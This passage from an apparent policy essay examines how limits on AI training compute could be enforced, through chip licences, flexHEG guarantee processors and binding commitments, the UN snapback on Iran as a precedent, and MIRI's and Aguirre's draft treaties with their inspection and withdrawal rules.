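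1. Each chip has a unique identity number that is very hard to change, and its firmware contains the regulator's public key.
2. The owner sends the regulator the chip's number. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file, the licence, which contains the chip's number, a serial number and an allowance of work.
3. The chip checks the signature and its own number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, so that the owner cannot use a licence twice.
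4. While the chip runs, a counter subtracts from the allowance.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The owner can request licences by email and carry them to the chip by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection.

The regulator stops a chip by declining to renew its licence. A direct order to stop would be less reliable because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Blocking a renewal would only shut down the owner's own equipment.

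*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip licences that, when they expire, either shut the chip down or reduce its capacity. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have described a version that cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, a month of training would take more than eight years.

### From a licence to a training limit

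Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP/s. During training they reach about 40 per cent of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just above the EU's threshold.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, and gives the example of a licence for 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up that licence in just under a week, so each chip would need five licences to finish the month. A regulator that stopped signing new licences could end the training run within about a week, unless the developer had saved some up. To prevent hoarding, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving proof that a chip had used its old ones.

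Shorter licences would let the regulator stop a run sooner, but the chip has to record each licence permanently in secure memory. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one for each licence, the average licence would have to last 18 days for the chip to work for five years. The chip could avoid this problem by sending the regulator a fresh random number to sign each time it needs permission.

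This kind of licence controls how long a chip runs but not what it computes. The same 50,000 licences would cover one large training run or thousands of small jobs. A regulator could issue too few licences to complete a 10^25 run in one month, but the developer could spread the run over two. Enforcing "no training run above X" requires a way to detect that work done on thousands of chips, perhaps months apart, went into the same model.

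### A processor that keeps count

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add that ability. David Dalrymple came up with the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned Petrie and colleagues to design it. The design has three parts.

The guarantee processor is a small, separate processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing between them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processor and chip. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and, in some versions, permanently disables the AI chip. The ruleset is software that determines what the guarantee processor allows, and authorised parties can update it.

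To limit a training run, the guarantee processors attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 in the spring. If the developer resumes in the autumn on different chips, the count starts at 8 × 10^24, and the processors block the work after another 2 × 10^24. A regulator would receive only a signed statement that the total stayed below the limit, without learning the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

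The compute thresholds in force today rely on developers' own calculations, which these receipts would replace. A developer could also prove that it had trained nothing above the limit by accounting for the full capacity of all its chips, including idle time.

A developer could get around the receipts by training several models that each stay under the limit and combining them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting limits low enough to account for this workaround. A developer could also move a model to ordinary chips and continue training it there, unless the ruleset kept large models on flexHEG devices.

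The monitoring would use some computing power, mostly to encrypt the data that chips exchange. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that an Nvidia H100 would use about 3 per cent of its computing capacity on this for its fastest links to other chips, and 0.5 per cent for its slower link to the wider network.

### Binding commitments

The chips' owner, instead of a government, can set the ruleset. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, an owner chooses a rule for its own chips and a period during which even the owner cannot remove it. Outsiders can verify through the chips that the commitment is in place.

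AI companies' promises to pause were not built into their chips. If Anthropic had locked its chips for a year against training any model above 10^26 FLOP, changing its policy in the sixth month would not have unlocked them. A commitment in hardware works like the gravel path in Posner and Vermeule's park, because it changes what the owner can physically do.

Two rivals could each accept a limit on condition that the other does the same. But that condition is difficult to build into the chips, and whoever commits first is at a disadvantage until the other follows. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the rivals take turns committing a portion of their chips. If each had 100,000 chips and committed 10,000 per turn, neither would ever have more than 10,000 more restricted chips than the other, so a rival that stopped halfway would gain little.

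The end of the period creates a similar problem. If both commitments expire on 31 December, each company has to guess what the other will do on 1 January, and may prepare a large training run in case the other does. Petrie and colleagues propose that participants renew well before expiry. With a renewal date of 1 October, a company that planned to leave would reveal this by not renewing, while its chips remained under the limit for another three months. Its rival could use that time to negotiate or prepare for the end of the agreement. If both companies renewed for twelve months each time, each would always have at least three months' warning.

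The companies would set the notice period according to the risks they feared. Three months might be enough to organise a training run but not to build a data centre. A longer period gives more protection but keeps a mistaken rule in force longer. The owner could not lift the limit early, even if it blocked work needed to repair a dangerous model. The rivals might agree in advance that the chips could be released early if both signed, but both would then have to resist the temptation to use that power.

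A binding commitment covers only the chips that carry it, so a company could still buy or rent others. Nothing in the design forces the company to renew the commitment, either. It would therefore not restrain a company that never wanted a limit, and is most useful between rivals who both want restraint but do not trust each other to keep to it.

### Limits on connections between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a manufacturer could also limit what a group of chips can do by slowing its links to other groups. One proposal would restrict communication outside an approved group, or pod, to less than 1 gigabyte a second. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second. During ordinary training, groups of chips regularly have to share corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes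 each, the corrections total 140 gigabytes, which takes about a sixth of a second to send over the fast link and more than two minutes over the restricted one.

A limit on how fast chips can communicate, built into the wiring, would need no renewal and no regulator. But developers are learning to train models with much less communication, so slow connections hinder them less than they used to. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has worked out a speed limit that would prevent the largest training runs without harming scientific computing.

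FlexHEG could set such limits in software by letting a chip decrypt data only from approved partners. The authorities could then change the size of the group, but this would also give somebody the power to abolish the limit.

### Who can sign the limit away

How long a limit in a chip lasts depends on who can change it and how. Petrie's firmware version could be defeated in two ways. The regulator could sign licences so large that they never expired in practice, or the manufacturer, which holds the key for firmware updates, could release a version without the licence check, which owners would be glad to install.

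If a single official held the signing key, that official could loosen the limit on every chip with an update. The limit would then be much easier to undo than a statute and about as easy to undo as an executive order, though the public might not notice the change.

Owners have a reason not to install updates that tighten a rule. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that rulesets expire. For example, the guarantee processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if the owner has not installed it.

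Building the check into the circuit would prevent people from bypassing it through the firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of "security blocks" throughout a chip, each controlling an essential function and requiring its own licence. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. The regulator's public key would be part of the wiring, so nobody could replace it after manufacture. Each block's allowance would start at zero whenever the chip was switched on, and each licence would be valid only for a newly generated random number.

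This design stops a regulator from issuing a permanent release in advance, but it does not make the limit permanent. A government that wanted to end the limit could publish the private key or run a server that signed every request automatically. Every owner could then get a licence, although the circuit would still check each one.

Sharing the power to sign makes the limit harder to undo. Suppose nine regulators hold keys and six must sign to relax a rule. Any four can then block the change. But if renewing licences also takes six signatures, any four can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. A drafter should therefore set the two numbers separately, such as three signatures for a routine renewal and seven to weaken a rule. Petrie and Aarne allow for this in their proposal, where different kinds of update could need approval from different parties.

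They also note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. Six regulators could then vote to let any one of them sign updates alone, just as a legislature can repeal a two-thirds requirement by simple majority if the requirement does not apply to its own repeal. Dalrymple's original concept would have prevented this by restricting what future rulesets could contain. Petrie and colleagues think such restrictions are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define the forbidden changes precisely and enforce the ban with a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even if they managed it, the people who set the rules might not agree to limit their own power.

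| Design | Who can relax the limit | If nobody renews or updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed in the circuit, with no key | Nobody, without replacing the chip | The limit stays |
| Licence signed by one regulator | That regulator | The chip halts or slows down |
| Licence signed by several regulators | The required number acting together | The chip halts or slows down |
| Updatable ruleset with no expiry date | Whoever can sign updates | The old rules stay |
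| Ruleset that expires | Whoever can sign updates | The chip stops or keeps only basic functions |
| Binding commitment | Nobody until it expires, if no update can remove it | The owner is free again |

Anyone who fears that officials will neglect a rule might prefer licences, because the chips stop working if nobody acts. But the same chips may run hospital software or a bank's fraud checks, so a government would be under great pressure to sign new licences before they stopped, as Congress was to cancel the pay-as-you-go cuts. The threat of letting licences lapse would be more credible if the chips lost only the ability to join large training runs.

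Losing the keys could be worse than misusing them, because if every copy of a private key disappeared, the chips that depended on it would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock them all. Separate keys would also slow a lawful repeal slightly, since the government would have to release each batch separately.

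### How close the designs are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Governments could already use some of them, including cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls. Ansari classes counting operations on the chip, off-switches and flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and classes two other mechanisms as speculative: connection limits built into chips, and systems that need several parties' signatures before a training run can start.

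The H100 already has some of the features such a chip would need, since it counts the operations it performs and checks that its firmware is genuine. But Nvidia designed those counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them a weak basis for policing an owner who wants to cheat. In 2024 Petrie thought that a firmware version of offline licensing could take as little as 12 months to reach both new chips and those already sold.

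Building the mechanism into new chips would take longer. Ansari repeats a 2024 estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stop being useful for the most advanced AI 2.7 to 3.9 years later, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition would be complete between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

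These estimates are not fully independent, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both. They also do not come from chipmakers' schedules. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest data centres now planned, but in April 2026 Ansari found that it still needed research. A version that companies fit to existing servers could arrive sooner, though it would be easier to separate from the chips it controls.

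Every version is still vulnerable to tampering. Petrie and Aarne think that a government's specialists could probably defeat the best enclosures now available. Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than impossible. That would be enough where inspectors visit and the owner fears getting caught, but not for a binding commitment, which has to hold even after the owner has decided to break it openly.

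### The chips already sold

New rules for new chips leave the old ones as they are. Suppose that from a certain day every new chip complies, that no old chip is retired, and that the world's total stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the share under control is

1 − 1/g^t.

If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, the old chips make up 1/2.3, or 43 per cent, of the total after one year, and the other 57 per cent comply. The compliant share rises to 81 per cent after two years and 92 per cent after three.

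Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI put average annual growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold and estimated that the stock tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the whole stock will settle close to it, so 2.6-fold is a reasonable figure to use now.

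| Yearly growth of the stock | Covered after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 3-fold | 67% | 89% | 96% |

These percentages understate the problem, because the old chips can still do as much work as before even as their share of the total falls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Fewer than one in a thousand of those would be enough for the month-long run of 10^25 FLOP described above.

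The stock also keeps growing while engineers develop the new chips. If development took two years and the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the uncontrolled stock would be almost seven times its present size when the first compliant chip went on sale. Three years later, 94 per cent of capacity would comply, but the remaining 6 per cent would still be almost seven times the world's total AI computing power today. These estimates of the uncontrolled stock are upper limits because chips wear out, although a rule that applies only to new chips gives owners a reason to keep old ones running longer. If a tenth of all new capacity came from manufacturers outside the rule, the share of capacity that complied could never exceed 90 per cent.

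Governments would therefore have to find the existing chips as well. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced about 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. The search for facilities covered only large sites and used public sources, so a government with legal powers could find more. Once inspectors knew where older chips were, they might monitor them from outside by measuring power use and network traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that nobody knows whether such checks would work in every case, and that hidden sites become harder to find as violations require less computing power.

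*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware controls should be judged by whether they make evasion harder, even if some chips escape them. This is a fair test for export controls, which do some good by slowing a rival down, but it is too lenient for a halt meant to prevent even one catastrophic training run. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the largest AI projects and that intelligence agencies would still have to look for the rest.

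### Surveillance, sabotage and the key-holder

A processor that monitors everything a chip does could be used to spy on the chip's users. Petrie and colleagues reply that the processor would check the work locally and send out only its conclusion. They propose publishing the design so that outsiders could search it for hidden functions and take sample chips apart to confirm that the chips match the design. They also argue that governments determined to monitor people's computer use can already do so.

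They acknowledge limits to their reply. Dalrymple wanted a device that never had to report to any authority, but they expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns each chip and where it is. A later update could make the chips report more. They think the best protection is to use flexHEG only for verification, and perhaps for binding commitments, with no way to force an update on an owner. That would largely answer the privacy objection, but flexHEG could then no longer impose rules on owners who do not want them.

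Saboteurs could exploit any mechanism that can stop a chip. In flexHEG, the system that disables a chip after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie recommends that licences last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection before the chips stopped. These precautions are aimed at outsiders and would not prevent a regulator that legally holds the key from refusing to renew a critic's licence, or a government from shutting down another country's chips during a trade dispute.

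Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote shutdown, because it would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. Petrie and colleagues concede that global control of computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They prefer one ruleset for everybody to a regulator that decides case by case, and would require several major states to approve the rules. Where licences remained, the authorities could prove which ones they had issued. But a group of states can also abuse its power, for example by agreeing on rules that keep its own companies ahead.

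Their strongest safeguard is a set of basic uses that would stay available even if every licence expired, which they compare to a bill of rights. The set could include any work on a small group of chips, and approved tasks such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. Owners could rely on these uses only if no authority could take them away, but then nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the set. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling 2.8-fold a year, after five years a permanently exempt group of 1,000 chips could do what takes about 170,000 of the same chips today.

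## International agreements: the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran, and draft treaties on AI

Rival states are unlikely to let one of them control everyone's chips, so a worldwide limit on AI would need an agreement and a way to respond to violations. Responding usually takes a new decision, which the violator or its allies can block. In 2015 the United Nations Security Council avoided this problem with Iran by arranging for sanctions to return automatically. Under the most detailed draft treaty on AI, the response would depend on decisions that the United States and China could each veto.

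### How the snapback worked

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit the programme in return for relief. The other participants in the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, endorsed the deal and provided for the old sanctions to end. It also set out a procedure for bringing them back, which diplomats call the snapback:

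1. A participating state notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. A 30-day clock starts. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. To pass, that resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members.
4. If it has not passed when the 30 days end, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

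Russia or China can normally protect an accused state by vetoing a resolution to punish it. Under the snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, so a veto would bring them back. Any permanent member that took part in the deal could therefore restore the sanctions alone. This power was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

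### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States was the first country to try to restore the sanctions. On 20 August 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was violating the deal. President Trump had left the deal in May 2018, but Pompeo argued that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States by name as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members replied that a state could not leave the deal and still use its procedure. The Council's president declined to act, and nobody put a resolution to a vote. The United States declared the sanctions restored in September, but almost every other government ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

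France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, although the deal set a limit of 3.67 per cent. The three governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power expired. They offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree.

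On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (midnight GMT). The nine votes against relief would have been enough to pass new sanctions under the ordinary procedure, but Russia or China would have vetoed them, so the sanctions returned only because the default was reversed.

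The old resolutions again prohibited Iran from enriching uranium and from working on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They also restored an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and provisions for inspecting Iranian cargo. The European Union reinstated its own sanctions on 29 September, including a ban on buying Iranian oil.

Russia and China called the return of the sanctions void. They argued that the three European governments had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. On 18 October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. Russia also warned the UN Secretary-General against reviving the committee and expert panel that had monitored the sanctions.

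The snapback could therefore restore a legal duty over the objections of two permanent members, but not force them to comply. Given these disputes, a similar clause for AI should say whether a state that has left or broken the agreement can still file a complaint, and name an official whose record of the complaint starts the countdown.

A snapback also requires earlier sanctions that can be restored. The Security Council had already imposed sanctions on Iran, but an AI treaty would start with none. Its members could create sanctions when they joined, for example by each passing a ban on selling AI chips to the others and suspending it for as long as the treaty held.

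### A treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Researchers have drafted AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed some principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a much longer draft in November 2025. In support of the draft, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

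*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would be run by an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China, and every Council decision would need the consent of both. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

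| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Runs in the middle band could use only methods on an approved list, and the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

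MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before training, and afterwards may be too late. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

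Better algorithms are another reason for a low number. The treaty was expected to take effect one or two years after it was drafted. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match what had taken 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and other models just behind the leaders in 2025.

The obvious objection is that the treaty would forbid runs too small to interest regulators today, since 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. A run of this size costs around a million dollars, so the prohibition would apply to universities and small companies as well as a few very large ones.

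Legislators chose the existing thresholds to decide who should report and test, not what to prohibit, so those thresholds do not show that 10^24 FLOP is too low. But no calculation leads to 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI calls the number a best guess and concedes that adopting it would be a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence. The choice depends on how a government weighs the benefits of the forbidden models against a danger that nobody can yet measure.

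### Aguirre's higher caps

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a limit a thousand times higher. Countries would agree on two caps and enforce them at home. The first, starting at 10^27 FLOP, would limit all the computation that goes into a model's output. When Aguirre proposed it in 2025, no developer had trained a model with that much computation. The second, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s, would limit how fast a system can compute while it runs. Developers would have to report their totals once they exceeded 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

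Aguirre's cap on speed covers the computing power a model uses when it answers, which training thresholds leave out. If an H100 sustains about 10^15 FLOP/s, the cap would allow one system to use up to about 100,000 H100s at once.

Chips would help enforce the law through location checks, connection limits and licences that expire. Aguirre notes that renewing a licence could require signatures from several "governors".

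Both caps would be "adjustable as appropriate", but Aguirre gives no formula for adjusting them and names no international body to do it. He expects that they may have to fall. He notes that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year, and that a limit would not stay useful for long if the same happened with the most capable systems. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^27 FLOP at first would need only 6.4 × 10^25 after three years. He proposes strict liability and licensing to deal with dangerous systems that the caps miss.

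The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits research into more efficient ways of training general AI and into better AI chips. They argue that without these bans, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors monitor would have to fall by two-thirds every year. The draft starts at 16 H100 chips, so within three years inspectors would have to track single chips.

To enforce the research ban, officials would interview scientists, track where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this conceivable. But a small group working on a new method with ordinary computers could easily escape notice. In the United States, the ban would also raise a harder First Amendment question than a limit on computation. The closest precedent is the rule that makes certain nuclear information secret from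 the moment somebody creates it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional.

### Registering the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and give the technical body a register of the chips. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

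New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. The draft would halt production at any factory inspectors could not monitor. Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, and the proposal suggests a similar arrangement.

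At declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs far more communication than running a model does. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

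### What inspectors could find

These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the limit falls. They put the smallest cluster that inspectors could practically find at about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site that large needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

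The table compares this with how quickly a hidden cluster could break each limit, using the MIRI draft's assumption that an H100 sustains about 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Mostly possible, unless the owner conceals the site |
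| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Hard, because the cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 4 months | More than 300 years | The cluster fits in a 12-metre container |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the MIRI limit in less than two weeks and would probably go unnoticed. Breaking Aguirre's limit within a year would take more than 30,000 chips. MIRI's lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to verify. MIRI acknowledges that larger runs are easier to notice, but says it gave this little weight. It also acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

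Both limits are less secure because chips can be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and they estimate that around a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. But their boundary of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, particularly with help from whistleblowers. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for chips that existed when the treaty began.

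### Who decides on a response

Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspects another of breaking the treaty could ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

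Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. A challenge inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The same default in an AI treaty would at least prevent the accused party from vetoing an inspection. It would not guarantee that anyone requested one, and no member of the convention did so in its first 25 years.

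Sanctions have the same weakness, because the Council can call for them, or require a country to give up chips, only if both members agree. The draft also allows each country to take "protective actions" on its own, ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres, when it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence. These actions are meant as a last resort, and the acting country must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

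The threat of an air strike might deter a small state from running a secret project. Between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, a strike could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, and a promise not to retaliate would offer little reassurance. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore face the least credible penalties. Automatic sanctions would give them a response stronger than a complaint but short of an attack.

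The MIRI draft handles changes to its own limits more cautiously. The head of the technical body can tighten a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it. Either country can therefore restore the looser rule by withholding its consent. Under the snapback, by contrast, 30 days of inaction brought the sanctions back.

Amendments also need only the Council's agreement, so Washington and Beijing could rewrite the treaty for everybody else. They could weaken it very easily if both wanted to, but it would be hard while they disagreed. The treaty has no end date, and its articles set no test for lifting the halt. The paper suggests conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, but leaves the details open. In practice the halt would last until both governments wanted it to end or one of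 them left.

### Leaving the treaty

A country could withdraw from the MIRI agreement with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Arms-control treaties commonly contain this clause, and each country judges for itself whether it applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, the country would have to remove or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. MIRI found no clear precedent for this requirement. After leaving, the country would remain subject to protective actions.

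North Korea shows that such terms can achieve little against a determined government. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. A country that planned to race for superintelligence could likewise refuse to dismantle anything, or cheat without giving notice.

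Domestic law can make withdrawal harder. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as Trump did in 2019 from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach the same condition to an AI treaty. No court has tested the NATO provision, and a later Congress could repeal it.

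For most countries, the strongest reason to stay in the treaty would be access to chips. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, so a country that imports all its chips would soon fall behind if it left. But China has its own chip industry, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that Chinese owners already have 1.12 million advanced AI chips. If those chips matched H100s, 1% of them could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day. An embargo would restrict what China could build later, but it would not prevent China from breaking the treaty's limit immediately.

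Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms but leave them out of their draft. In one, offline licensing, several states hold keys, so the others could disable China's licensed chips if it left the agreement. However, Chinese factories could then make chips without the lock, and a few thousand would be enough to break the limit within days. The licences would delay a country with its own factories by perhaps months, and only if inspectors had prevented it from secretly stockpiling chips beforehand.

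The parties would also have to agree on how many signatures a renewal needed. China would want enough friendly key-holders to protect its chips from an American shutdown, but the same key-holders could keep those chips running after China left the treaty.

Another mechanism is a pair of kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters. These would discourage both countries from leaving, but they would also give each a reason to attack first. A government about to leave could disable its rival's chips before withdrawing. The rival would probably retaliate in kind, and the country that could replace its chips faster would gain an advantage. A third mechanism avoids this by placing the chips in other countries, which could confiscate them if their owner withdrew, but neither power is likely to keep its most important computers there.

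### Whether a state can prove restraint

Each government would also want to know whether the other intended to keep its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that feared this strongly enough might attack first.

A promise may be credible today because breaking it would have serious consequences, but those consequences could look trivial to a government that AI had made far more powerful than all the others. Governments and their aims also change, so a rival can infer little about the next president from evidence that the current one is sincere. A public promise is therefore weak evidence of what a government will do, particularly if voters would reward a leader for breaking it. Measures that remove the ability to break a promise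 are stronger but technically harder.

A ban on building superintelligence avoids part of this problem. A government would have to show what its chips are doing now, which is easier than proving what it would do with overwhelming power later. But it can show this only for the chips it declares. Inspecting known sites cannot rule out hidden ones, so a rival would also have to be able to find undeclared clusters before it could rely on that proof.

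Complete proof may be unnecessary, however. Patell and Guest point out that rivals are uncertain about what AI will make possible and what the United States intends, so a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent a war. Similarly, two countries under an AI treaty might accept some risk of small secret projects if they expected to discover a large one in time. That would be a reason to start near Aguirre's limit, which inspectors have a better chance of checking, and lower it as detection improves. But better algorithms could allow dangerous systems to be built below the limit before inspectors could enforce a lower one.

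## Fiscal and technical enforcement compared

Once governments set a limit on AI, they have to make developers comply. They can make violations expensive with fines and taxes, or use equipment that will not carry out the forbidden act.

### Who acts, and what remains possible

| Question | Fine | Tax | Chip that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act when the trigger occurs? | An official, who has to prove a violation | The taxpayer, who files a return | Nobody, because the chip stops without a new licence |
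| Is the forbidden act still possible? | Yes, at the risk of a fine | Yes, and it is lawful | Not on that chip, unless someone breaks the lock |
| What does a mistake cost? | Money, which the government can refund | Money, which the government can refund | Lost work, which nobody can restore |
| How do people evade it? | They hide the act or use a firm with no assets | They move or relabel the activity | They use other chips or break the lock |
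| What happens on the day of repeal? | Old fines usually stay due | The tax stops | The chips keep checking until someone releases them |

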